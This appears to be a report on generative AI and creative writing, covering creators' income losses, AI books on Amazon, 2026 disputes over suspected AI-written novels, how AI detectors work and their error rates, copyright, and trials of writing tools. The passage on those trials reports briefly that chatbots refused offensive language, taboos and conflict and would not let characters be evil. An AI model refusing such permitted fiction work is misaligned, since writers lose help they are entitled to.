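People also write to formulas. The *Fabula* paper lists several that writers learn from manuals, including Aristotle's three acts, Freytag's pyramid of rising and falling action, and the Hero's Journey, in which a hero leaves home, faces trials and returns changed. It describes many such structures as characteristically Western and contrasts them with *kishōtenketsu*, a four-part form common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean stories. Romance publishers expect a happy ending, and critics have long complained that MFA programmes teach everyone the same restrained style. The metaphor of time as a river goes back to Heraclitus, so a model that falls back on it may be reproducing a human habit.

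Several studies compare AI output with human writing and mostly find the human writing more varied. But the people in Doshi and Hauser's experiment and in Agarwal and colleagues' were strangers working separately. Neither study compared AI stories with, for example, a hundred human-written romances from one publisher, where the difference might be much smaller. New comparisons are also getting harder to make. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but abandoned the results because they suspected a language model had written most of the metaphors.

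Sameness within a genre partly serves readers, who buy a romance because they know roughly how it will end. Readers don't seek the same repetition in the names and images a model uses most often, such as a heroine called Elara, which can turn up in a thriller or a ghost story as easily as in a romance. Writers also rebel against human schools of writing, and a student who dislikes one teacher's style can find another teacher. A writer who is tired of one chatbot's style can switch to a competitor, but Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the change may be small.

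## Effects on creative work and income

Writers can lose work to AI even when its writing is repetitive, because many clients will accept something ordinary if it is cheap enough. How much work creators have lost is hard to establish, because surveys show what creators think has happened to them, sales and job data don't always show why a market changed, and forecasts are even less certain.

### What creators report

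Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 literary agents and publishing staff between February and May 2025. According to the University of Cambridge, 39 percent of the novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, 85 percent expected it to reduce their future income, and 51 percent thought it likely to replace their work entirely. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that some novelists lost income to competing AI-generated books and to imitations sold under real authors' names. Others had lost the copywriting or translation work that supported their fiction.

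In a January 2024 Society of Authors survey of British authors, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). When the Association of Illustrators asked a similar question in 2026, 46 percent of its 549 respondents said they had lost a job because the client chose AI, as Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*. More than half said their income had fallen.

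Photographers report even more lost work. In January 2026, about 600 of the Association of Photographers' roughly 3,000 members answered its survey, and 58 percent of them said they had lost work to generative AI (PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*). They licensed 65 percent fewer commissioned images than before, yet their incomes had risen 10 percent in a year. They may have raised their fees or found other work, or the photographers who lost the most may have left the association.

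All these surveys rely on volunteers, and people who have lost work have more reason to answer. The true share among the photographers' members would be 12 percent if none of the 2,400 who did not reply had lost work, and 92 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot narrow the range by much. The Society of Authors received 787 responses after inviting its 12,500 members and other authors.

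The financial losses are even less certain. The photographers reported an average loss of £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier. PetaPixel gives the total as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", which must be a misprint for £1.012 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives 29, so the average may be based on only 29 photographers who named a sum.

Creators also have to guess why they lost work. Clients who stop calling seldom explain whether they switched to AI, cut the advertising budget or found a cheaper illustrator. "Lost work" can also mean anything from one small job to half a year's income. The surveys are therefore good evidence of losses in several trades, but they don't reliably measure how large those losses are.

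### Freelance work before and after ChatGPT

Online freelance platforms keep records of jobs and payments, so researchers can see what changed after ChatGPT came out. Most researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in work exposed to AI with the change in work that AI affects less. This helps them avoid attributing a general slump to AI.

Suppose postings for writing jobs fall from 1,000 a month to 700, while postings for manual work fall from 1,000 to 900 (invented figures). If writing jobs would otherwise have followed the same trend as manual work, 900 would have remained. The estimated effect of AI is then:

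700 ÷ 900 − 1 = −22 percent

The estimate depends on that assumption and would be wrong if, for example, companies were cutting their marketing budgets at the same time for other reasons.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand fell substantially in markets exposed to AI. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes later research. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell 21 percent relative to more manual jobs, and postings for image creation fell 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues found large declines in writing and translation, which were steepest for short-term jobs.

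Other estimates are much smaller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which freelancers in writing occupations exposed to AI got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. This is compatible with the larger estimate, which counts jobs on offer rather than what each freelancer received. When demand falls and some freelancers give up, those who stay share the remaining work. The review cites another study that found this pattern in writing and translation, though demand fell faster than the number of freelancers. The smaller estimate also covers only the short term.

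Experience does not seem to have protected freelancers from the effects of generative AI. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers fared no better than others and may have fared worst. One possible reason is that they charge more, so clients save more by replacing them.

These studies are better evidence of cause than the surveys, but they mostly measure the effects of early models. They also cover only work that clients buy through platforms, so they would miss a novelist who writes brochures for three regular clients.

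### National earnings and Hollywood jobs

The fall in freelance demand does not show up clearly in artists' overall earnings. Gallup describes a study in the Journal of Cultural Economics that used Gallup workforce surveys and federal labour data and found little evidence that generative AI had broadly reduced artists' pay in the United States. The sharp fall in wages that many people expected had not occurred in occupations whose tasks overlap heavily with what language models can do.

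This is reassuring about the average, but an average can hide large differences, such as those between a full-time composer with a steady salary and a copywriter who has lost two of five clients. Occupational wage data also include little information about people who have left the occupation, and they may miss side work altogether.

Hollywood employment has fallen sharply, but AI probably did not cause most of the drop. The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 percent fewer than a year earlier. Strikes stopped production for months of that season. Studios had also begun to spend less on streaming series after years of rapid growth, and some productions had moved to places with lower costs. AI models in 2023 could not do a staff writer's job, and the Guild's new contract removed much of the potential savings from using them. AI may have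 slowed the recovery since then, but this is hard to determine because studios do not have to explain why they hire fewer writers.

### More books, and how many good ones

Book sales offer a more direct test. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied a sample of more than 330,000 ebooks, representing the ten million that Amazon released between 2020 and 2025. This is the NBER research that found that monthly releases had tripled and that about half of the 2025 books contained AI text. To compare AI books with the rest, they ran extracts from about 48,000 titles through an AI detector.

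Their main measure of quality, the number of reader ratings adjusted for a book's age, reflects how popular a book is, not whether critics would admire it. AI books were expected to have 61 percent fewer ratings after six years than other books from the same category and month.

The average can fall while the number of reasonably popular books rises. Suppose a category used to release 1,000 books a month, of which 300 found a modest readership, and now releases 3,000, of which 500 do. The success rate has dropped from 30 to 17 percent, but readers have 200 more books they might enjoy. Reimers and Waldfogel found roughly this pattern. Growth in releases did not detectably improve the 200 most popular new books in each category and month, but it did improve the books ranked below them.

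Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by about 7 percent in 2025, when 2.4 times as many books were released as in 2022. The estimate ranges from 3 to 10 percent depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they had suggested an eventual gain of a quarter to a half, so the benefit looks much smaller than it first did. AI has greatly increased the number of books and somewhat increased the number of moderately popular ones, but there is no sign that it has produced more of the most popular ones.

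AI books do worse than other books mostly because of who writes them. Authors who sold little before 2023 were more likely to adopt AI, and when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

### Whether human authors earn less

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since 2023, and that books without detected AI text kept about as many readers as before. They conclude that AI has not displaced these authors. But an author can publish more books and still earn less from each.

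In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied revenue from 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full texts through an AI detector and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated made up 20 percent of titles but only 12.1 percent of sales around the time of release.

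Over the study period, the number of books that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by 54 percent. This figure exaggerates the problem. The sample begins with books released in January 2023 and keeps adding new ones, so the number of selling books was bound to rise sharply. Most novels sell best soon after release, so a growing stock of older books would lower the average even if nobody used AI.

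The researchers' other comparison avoids this by counting only pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days of sales. By that measure, average revenue for books with no detected AI text fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose 35 percent in the eighth, which covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror, and where AI books had appeared latest and in the smallest numbers. These results fit the idea that AI books reduce sales revenue for human-written ones, but they don't prove it, because a change in readers' tastes could produce the same pattern, and revenue had risen in 2024 before it fell.

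Reimers and Waldfogel included travel guides and self-help books and counted readers' ratings, while Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues counted dollars in the genres where self-publishing is strongest. A romance novelist could keep as many readers but earn less if prices fell. The evidence that AI has reduced human authors' earnings is therefore strongest for self-published genre fiction, though it is not conclusive even there.

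### What the $81 estimate leaves out

The argument that AI will replace novelists often rests on cost. In the experiment where readers preferred fine-tuned imitations of famous authors, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also calculated what the imitations cost. Fine-tuning cost $25 per million tokens, and generating 100,000 words of text cost another $3. For the median author, whose books came to about 3.1 million tokens, the total was:

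3.12 × $25 + $3 = $81

Fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating a novel with it cost $25 to $276 in computing, depending on how much the author had published. The writers in the experiment would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, so the computing cost was typically about 0.3 percent of their fee. Fine-tuning is a one-off expense, so a second novel from the same model would cost only $3.

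The $81 buys only raw text, as the researchers acknowledge, so a publisher could still have reason to pay a person even if readers like the imitation at least as much and it costs 99.7 percent less. Each short passage in the experiment followed a detailed account of what should happen. A 100,000-word novel would need more than 220 such accounts that add up to a story, and somebody would then have to revise the passages into one book.

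All figures in the following budget are invented except those in the first row. The budget assumes that planning and revising the AI's draft takes 300 hours at $30 an hour.

| | Human writer | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | $25,000 | $81 |
| Planning and revision | included in the fee | $9,000 |
| Professional editing | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cover and marketing | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $33,000 | $17,081 |

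The saving is now 48 percent, and it would be 71 percent if better software cut the human work to 50 hours. Either saving would matter a great deal to a publisher, but its size depends far more on the cost of human labour than on the $81.

Many people buy a Margaret Atwood novel because she wrote it, and a seller cannot honestly put her name on an AI imitation. Judge Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey v. Meta* that famous authors would therefore lose few sales to AI-generated books, while unknown authors might never get noticed. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon disagree, because readers in their study liked imitations of even very distinctive authors. But those readers chose between two unsigned passages, so the study did not test how much an author's name affects readers' choices.

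A more basic problem is that few novelists earn a fee like the $25,000. A publisher usually buys a first novel after the author has written it, and pays an advance that may be much smaller. Self-published authors pay nobody for the writing, but AI-generated text lets them publish ten books where they used to publish one, as Coral Hart's output shows. Novelists therefore have more to fear from a crowded market than from a publisher replacing them with a model.

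### The most exposed work, and why side jobs matter

The cost argument applies much better to commercial work, where clients do pay by the word or picture and can check a short piece, such as a product description, in a minute. The steep fall in short-term freelance jobs is consistent with that argument. Routine translation is similarly exposed, and some translators have lost the choice of whether to use AI. In the Society of Authors' survey, 8 percent had used it because a publisher or other client asked them to.

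In the Cambridge survey, 66 percent of all respondents called romance authors "extremely threatened", and about 60 percent said the same of thriller and crime writers. Readers of these genres buy many books and like familiar plots. Subscriptions may add to the pressure, because Amazon's Kindle Unlimited lets subscribers borrow as many of its books as they like for a monthly fee, so trying an unknown author costs nothing extra. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues found that human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited.

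Literary novelists seem safer by this reasoning, but many of them depend on income from commercial writing, which is more exposed to AI. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022. Collett told the University of Cambridge that freelance copywriting and translation are "rapidly drying up".

A novelist might earn $10,000 a year from books and $10,000 from copywriting, in line with the medians for full-time American authors. If clients cut the copywriting by 60 percent, the novelist's income falls to $14,000, and the novelist may need a full-time job in another field to pay the rent. If that job reduces writing time from 15 hours a week to five, a book that would have taken two years takes six, and the publisher and readers may lose interest in the meantime.

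This loss would not appear in any study of book sales, because the books would never be written, and their absence would be noticed only years later, if at all. Beginners are at particular risk because small commercial jobs are also how many writers learn to meet deadlines and take an editor's notes.

### The case that cheaper production helps creators

Cheaper tools have helped new creators before. Amazon's Kindle let authors publish without a traditional publisher from 2008, and some of their books became best-sellers. AI may be helping new authors in a similar way. AI text was detected in more than 40 percent of recent books by authors who started after 2022, compared with about 10 percent of those by returning authors. The most successful AI book in Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues' sample brought in $643,000 on 80,431 sales, before Amazon's share.

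Images provide the clearest evidence for both sides. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace before and after AI-generated images arrived. Many new sellers entered, and customers bought better and more varied images. But AI images replaced human-made ones, and the number of images made without AI fell. Customers and new sellers gained, while some existing artists lost.

Adobe, which sells AI tools to designers, is more optimistic. Its *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, and describes the change as "redistribution rather than replacement". Six months is a short time, and job postings mostly advertise salaried posts, so they reveal little about freelance commissions. The finding is still some evidence against the idea that employers have stopped hiring creative people.

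Lower costs help creators as a group only if customers spend more in total. If the price of an illustration halves and clients buy 30 percent more of them, illustrators' total income falls by 35 percent. Clients who could never afford an illustrator may now commission pictures for a menu or a newsletter, but they may use a generator instead. Demand for books is also limited by the time people have to read, however cheap books become.

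### Forecasts

Some novelists predict that AI will replace them, but their fear does not make this more likely. The warning in Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* is also a prediction, and it comes from a professional body that was lobbying for legislation.

Illustrators' earlier pessimism about their income has proved fairly accurate. In January 2024, 78 percent of illustrators in the Society of Authors' survey expected generative AI to reduce their income. By 2026, more than half of respondents to the Association of Illustrators' survey said their income had fallen. However, the two surveys polled different groups, and AI may not have caused every fall.

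Among the self-published novels that Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues tracked, those with substantial AI text grew from almost none of the sales in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Most of those books were written with models that developers have since replaced with better ones.

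## Disputes over undisclosed and suspected AI writing

Readers usually cannot tell from a book's cover or online listing whether AI wrote any of it. In 2026, publishers, agents and prize judges withdrew their support from several books because they suspected that AI had written at least part of the text. In the four best-known cases, the author denied the main charge, and the public evidence does not establish how much of the text AI wrote.

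### *Shy Girl* and the Falade deal

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette released it in Britain that autumn. Readers speculated for months that AI had written some of it, according to *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*, a FutureParty newsletter item that draws on The New York Times. In March 2026 Hachette withdrew the book and cancelled the American edition. Ballard told The New York Times that she had not used AI herself, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it.

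FutureParty's headline goes well beyond this by stating as fact that AI wrote the novel. If Ballard's account is right, the book contains AI-written text that she did not generate. Software that examines only the finished text could not tell whether she wrote the prompts.

In July Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his debut, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, from sale amid questions about AI. The lost deal was worth $2 million according to Foster (2026), in *Jerry Falade Debut Novel Cancelled After $2m Deal Collapses*, and $2.4 million according to other reports. Falade said he had used AI only for research. The withdrawal is not evidence of who wrote the book.

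### Thélyson Orélien

The case of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born author in Quebec, is much better documented. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), follows a Haitian man's journey through the Americas to Quebec. On 21 September 2026 it won the Prix du Roman Fnac, awarded by a jury of 400 booksellers and 400 readers. The same day, an anonymous account on X alleged that the AI detector Pangram had classified excerpts as "almost entirely" machine-written. The Canadian Press' *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards* (2026) describes what followed.

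Orélien denied using AI, and his Quebec publisher, Boréal, defended him. La Presse then reported that parts of articles he published between 2012 and 2014 were nearly identical to other people's work. The literary magazine ActuaLitté found a sentence that looked like an AI prompt in a 2023 text on his blog. On 25 September the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from consideration for its prize, one of the most prestigious in France. The academy called the book "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence", in a statement that Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) quotes in French.

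In October Orélien admitted the early plagiarism and apologised. He maintained that no sentence in the novel came from a machine, though he had used AI for research, such as looking up foreign expressions. He said he began the book in 2017 and finished a draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. A dated copy of that draft would have been strong evidence that the story was his, although he could still have had a model rewrite it later. The Canadian Press' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026) reports that he started compiling a record of how he wrote the book but gave up. Boréal received the manuscript in September 2025 and could not verify anything from before then.

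Boréal said on 14 October that a publisher's role was "not to demand proof from authors, but to stand by them". A week later it cut ties with Orélien. It had ordered an outside analysis of different versions of the manuscript, which found "AI markers" in the metadata, the hidden data about a file's history. Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026) reported this as an admission that AI was used to write the novel. But Boréal said it did not know how much AI had been used and would probably never have a definitive answer, according to The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026). Outsiders do not know what the markers were, so they cannot rule out that they came from the research Orélien admits to.

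The stylistic evidence is just as hard to interpret, because the same features have two competing explanations. Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, told the French press that she had suspected AI before using any detector, because of repeated phrasings, a habit of grouping things in threes and a very uniform style. Orélien says his style comes from a Haitian literary tradition in which "repetitions and rhythm carry a living speech". Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, argues that racial prejudice made people too quick to suspect a Black writer of fraud, and also blames the software and the institutions that relied on it. Samuel Fitoussi, a Le Figaro columnist who was part of the group behind the anonymous account, said that neither Orélien's politics nor the novel's subject was the motive.

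The Goncourt's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the exclusion by saying that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector one used (RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026)). Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they rely on similar patterns, so a style that misleads one may mislead another. The blog post and the metadata are more independent of each other. Together they make it very likely that AI was used for more than checking spelling, which Orélien concedes, but they do not show that a machine wrote most of the novel.

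### Kathryn O'Connor Mertens

In November the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a debut love story by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after a British publisher ran it through Pangram. The deals being cancelled reportedly include a two-book sale to Ullstein in Germany and offers from the Netherlands and Italy, according to *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) on Entangled Text, a news page run by a company that sells writing software.

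Mertens had more evidence of her own work than Orélien did. In a letter to colleagues, which the publicist Kathleen Schmidt reposted from another newsletter, O'Keefe wrote that Mertens had given her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plans, and had told her "categorically" that she had not used AI. O'Keefe, who wrote the letter on the day she learned of the concerns, still thought there was "a significant question-mark over the novel". Schmidt adds that two other detectors had not flagged the book.

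Mertens denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the book herself (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*). She is taking legal advice. So far, one detector's result is the only known evidence against her, and considerable evidence supports her account.

### How AI detectors work

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a text was written by a machine. Early ones mostly measured how predictable the text was to a language model. They calculated the average surprise of its tokens, in bits, and converted it into a number called perplexity:

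perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token)

A text that averages three bits of surprisal per token has a perplexity of 8, as if the writer had chosen each token from eight equally likely ones. Models tend to produce likely tokens, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But perplexity can also be low because a person wrote plainly or because the model was trained on the text, which is why some detectors classed the United States Constitution as AI-generated. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61 percent of the essays as machine-written, largely because their vocabulary was limited.

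Newer detectors such as Pangram learn from examples. Pangram's developers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, described the method in 2024. They start with a human document and have a language model write a "mirror" of it, with the same subject and length. They then train a classifier to tell the two apart. Next, they run the classifier on a large collection of human writing, generate mirrors of the texts it wrongly flags as AI-written, and train it again. This teaches the classifier to ignore features that human and AI writing share.

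The method works far better than measuring perplexity. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, found in 2025 that Pangram almost never flagged human-written passages of medium length or longer. The company gives a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. A Pangram flag is therefore much stronger evidence than one from a 2023 detector, but the tests were mostly on English text and may not predict its accuracy on a French novel that draws on Haitian oral style. Spero said there was no doubt that Orélien's book contained AI text, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and carried some uncertainty.

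A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss machine-written text. In the experiment where readers came to prefer fine-tuned models' imitations of famous authors, one detector caught 97 percent of the passages from prompted models but only one of the 30 passages (3 percent) from fine-tuned models. Detectors learn mostly from the output of ordinary assistants, so they recognise the habits that post-training instils. Fine-tuning on a novelist's books replaces many of those habits with the novelist's own.

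### What an error rate means for 1,000 submissions

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 10 percent are machine-written, and uses a detector that catches 97 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. It flags 97 of the 100 machine-written manuscripts and 9 of the 900 human ones. The share of accused writers who are honest is:

9 ÷ (9 + 97) = 8.5 percent

The false-positive rate is 1 percent, but about one accusation in twelve is false. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions, all of which are invented here except the two detection rates from the experiment and the company's one in 10,000:

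| Machine-written share | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Machine-written texts flagged | Honest writers flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 1% | 97 | 9 | 8.5% |
| 2% | 97% | 1% | 19.4 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 10%, all from fine-tuned models | 3% | 1% | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| 10% | 97% | 0.01% | 97 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

If Pangram's own figure holds for novels, a publisher would wrongly accuse about one honest writer in every 11,000 submissions like these, which is a good reason to take its results seriously. But the case in the third row could become more common as fine-tuning gets easier, because the writers most determined to deceive a publisher have the strongest reason to learn it.

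Scanning a book in pieces adds another risk. A 90,000-word novel contains 200 passages of 450 words. If the chance of a false alarm is only 0.1 percent for each passage, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the whole book is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18 percent

A single flagged excerpt should therefore be treated as weak evidence of AI writing, and flags on most of a book as much stronger evidence. Even then, the errors may not be independent, because a writing style that causes a false positive on one page may also cause them on many others.

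These problems matter much less when researchers use detectors to estimate how many books contain AI text. A few false alarms hardly change an estimate that half of them do, and no author loses a contract because of it. A publisher can reasonably treat a detector's flag as a reason to talk to an author, but ending a deal over one is much harder to justify when the author can produce eleven drafts.

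### Why publishers care who wrote the sentences

Publishers pay for exclusive rights, but purely machine-generated text cannot be copyrighted in the United States. In March 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, prompts alone do not usually make someone the author of the output. If a chatbot wrote a whole novel from a short prompt, a rival publisher could print it without paying.

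Copyright partly protects works that mix human and AI-generated material. In 2023 the Copyright Office protected the text of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic by Kris Kashtanova with pictures from Midjourney, and the arrangement of its words and images, both of which were Kashtanova's work. It refused protection for the individual pictures. By the same reasoning, a novelist who rewrites most of an AI draft owns the new sentences and the creative arrangement of the whole, but anyone can copy the sentences left unchanged.

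An author who conceals AI-generated text may weaken the publisher's position in a later piracy lawsuit. Applicants for US copyright registration must disclose and disclaim any substantial AI-generated text, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly left out something that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. British law is more generous, since a 1988 statute protects some computer-generated works with no human author for 50 years, though the government has consulted on removing this protection.

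Publishers have a good copyright reason to ask about AI-generated sentences but almost none to ask about using AI for research or brainstorming, because copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, whoever supplies them.

### Contracts, drafts and labels

Many contracts now include a warranty in which the author promises that the work contains no AI text. O'Keefe had one in her agency agreement with Mertens, as well as a spoken assurance, but she still wasn't confident enough to keep selling the book. A warranty mainly determines who bears the loss if the promise is false, and does not help anyone find out whether it is.

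A recent dispute over a book cover shows the same weakness. Tor withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, by Ilona Andrews, after confirming that the art involved generative AI, which both the author's and the artist's contracts banned. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that two artists had warned about the art in Instagram comments. Andrews now plans to request the project files for all commissioned art. These files normally keep a painting's separate layers, which are tedious to fake.

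A novelist accused of using AI can offer drafts as evidence of human work. A version history that records thousands of small changes over two years is good evidence, particularly if a third party, such as an agent or a cloud service, held the copies before the dispute began. Drafts that an author produces only after an accusation are weaker evidence, because a model can also write a rough early version of a finished chapter. Someone can also retype generated text by hand. An honest novelist who writes over the same file each day may have no earlier drafts to show.

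Other schemes let authors declare that they did the writing. The Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025, and Yaktu reports that the French publisher Éditions de l'Observatoire has announced a "100% human" label. These labels mostly rest on the author's word, so a dishonest author can use one, though they would then be lying rather than just failing to disclose AI use. If the labels become common, readers may start to suspect any book without one.

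Amazon relies on authors to disclose their own use of AI. Its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, requires them to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, even if they have edited the text heavily. They do not have to declare AI help with brainstorming or with correcting their own writing. This rule is more sensible than a ban on all AI use, which would have applied to the more than one-third of authors in BookBub's survey who used AI for research. However, when Amazon introduced the rule in 2023, it did not show the declarations to shoppers, so readers could not use them to avoid AI-generated books.

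A rule requires studios to tell screenwriters when material is AI-written, whereas novelists generally disclose AI-written material themselves and receive no such disclosures.

### How a label changes readers' ratings

Authors have reason to expect that readers will judge their work less favorably if they disclose using AI. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments in which more than 27,000 people rated pieces of creative writing. Participants who were told that AI had been involved rated the same text 6.2 percent lower on average. The researchers tried several ways of reducing this effect, with little success. It seemed to arise partly because people found the work less authentic.

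Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They then asked 556 people to choose between GPT-4's versions and Queneau's. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct "human" and "AI" labels, and some saw those labels swapped. A "human" label raised a passage's share of the choices by 13.7 percentage points. When 13 language models made the same choices, the effect was 34.3 points, a stronger bias against writing labeled as AI than people showed.

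The pattern is similar for pictures. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people images that were all AI-generated, but labelled some of them as human work. Participants rated the images labelled as human work more highly, and the difference was larger for profundity and worth than for how much they liked the picture.

These readers are not mistaken to consider the label if art is partly a relation between people, because it then tells them something relevant about the work, but they are biased if they are supposed to judge only the words. Either way, the label's effect is modest, and much smaller than the consequences for the authors in the 2026 cases.

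### Disclosure and the reward for concealment

The case for disclosure is that readers differ in whether they want to read AI writing, and they cannot choose unless they know when AI was used. Disclosure would also help honest writers, who are now suspected because others use AI secretly.

The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its 2027 edition of Orélien's novel, citing undisclosed use of AI. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Coral Hart, who generates hundreds of romances, advises authors who use AI not to disclose it. The cancellation was meant to discourage concealment, but writers who expect publishers to reject any book with AI text could follow Hart's advice instead.

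A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a book is worth V to its author if nobody suspects anything, disclosure removes a share s of that value, and exposure after concealment costs L. If q is the chance of exposure, concealment pays whenever:

q × L < s × V

Suppose a book is worth $20,000 to its author, and being exposed for hiding AI use would cost the author $60,000, including later contracts. If publishers refuse every book with disclosed AI text, disclosure loses the full $20,000, so the author gains by hiding it unless the chance of exposure is above 33 percent. If disclosure cost only 6 percent of the book's value, in line with the fall in ratings, the threshold would be 2 percent. Ratings are only a rough guide to sales, and many authors would be honest anyway. But publishers could probably get more honest disclosure by accepting some disclosed uses of AI than by buying a better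 detector.

Harsher penalties for exposure would also discourage concealment, by raising L. But they would fall equally on honest writers whom detectors wrongly flag, possibly including Mertens, and those writers can do little to avoid the risk.

Rie Kudan kept her Akutagawa Prize after volunteering that her novel contained some AI text. A novelist who had just won the Goncourt would now risk much more by saying the same.

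## How writers' criticisms change the design of tools

In 2022, nearly four years before Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, Google paid published authors to try out a writing assistant and report its faults. Some of the faults they found have since disappeared, but others turned up again in a trial that Google DeepMind published in June 2026.

### Early trials

In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) gave 13 writers eight weeks to write a short story with Wordcraft, a text editor with a chatbot for discussing the story and buttons for generating a premise, continuing a passage, adding detail or rewriting a sentence. The writers, who included Ken Liu and the novelist Robin Sloan, could use as much or as little generated text as they liked.

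None of the 13 writers who tried Wordcraft found it entirely suitable. They got some use from it for ideas and invented details, but nearly all noticed that its default voice was bland and rather elementary. The model also pulled unusual stories back towards familiar ones. When Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas wrote a romance between two women, it kept suggesting a male character or a friendship. When Yudhanjaya Wijeratne invented a town whose heroes were cartographers and builders, it steered the story towards a warrior fighting off invaders.

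Wordcraft suggested a character called Sarah for every author's story because of a fault in the tool itself. Each button sent the model a few hidden examples of the task, and several of them mentioned someone by that name.

*Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2022) tested Dramatron, a DeepMind program that builds a script in steps. The writer supplies a log line, a one- or two-sentence summary of the story. The program then generates a title, characters, a plot and finally dialogue, and the writer can edit the output of each step before going on. Fifteen people who worked in theatre, film or television spent about two hours each writing a script with it, and 13 of them were enthusiastic about working in steps.

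The writers were less happy that Dramatron made them start from a log line, and one would have preferred to start with a character and an obstacle. They also complained about stereotyped female characters and a lack of subtext. One said that characters walked in and announced what they wanted, as they do in students' plays. Dramatron generated each scene's dialogue without using the previous scene's dialogue, so consecutive scenes often did not fit together.

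A study of two hours, or even eight weeks, may be too short to show whether a writer will keep using a tool. *TombWriter* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) describes a longer study, in which Paolo Grigis and Antonella De Angeli followed professional playwrights for seven months. The playwrights enjoyed the project and found commercial chatbots useful for brainstorming and editing. But the chatbots avoided offensive language, taboos and conflict, which drama can hardly do without, and most of the playwrights eventually rejected them as unsuitable for writing plays.

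Better models have fixed some of these problems. Wordcraft's model could process only 1,024 tokens at once, fewer than some of the stories contained, while current models can process a whole novel. The tendency to avoid unpleasant characters has lasted longer. One Wordcraft author found that the software seldom let characters do mean things, and in the 2026 trial a performer could not get a newer tool to make a mother evil.

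### Fabula's story plan, scenes and beats

The newer tool was Fabula. Two of its developers, Piotr Mirowski and Richard Evans, had worked on Dramatron, and Fabula also builds a story from a plan. The story is a series of scenes, and each scene is a series of beats, which in Fabula are passages of up to about ten lines in which something significant happens. The writer can edit the story plan, the beat plan for each scene or the script itself. For the two sisters in their mother's kitchen, the entries might look like this (the content is invented):

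| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
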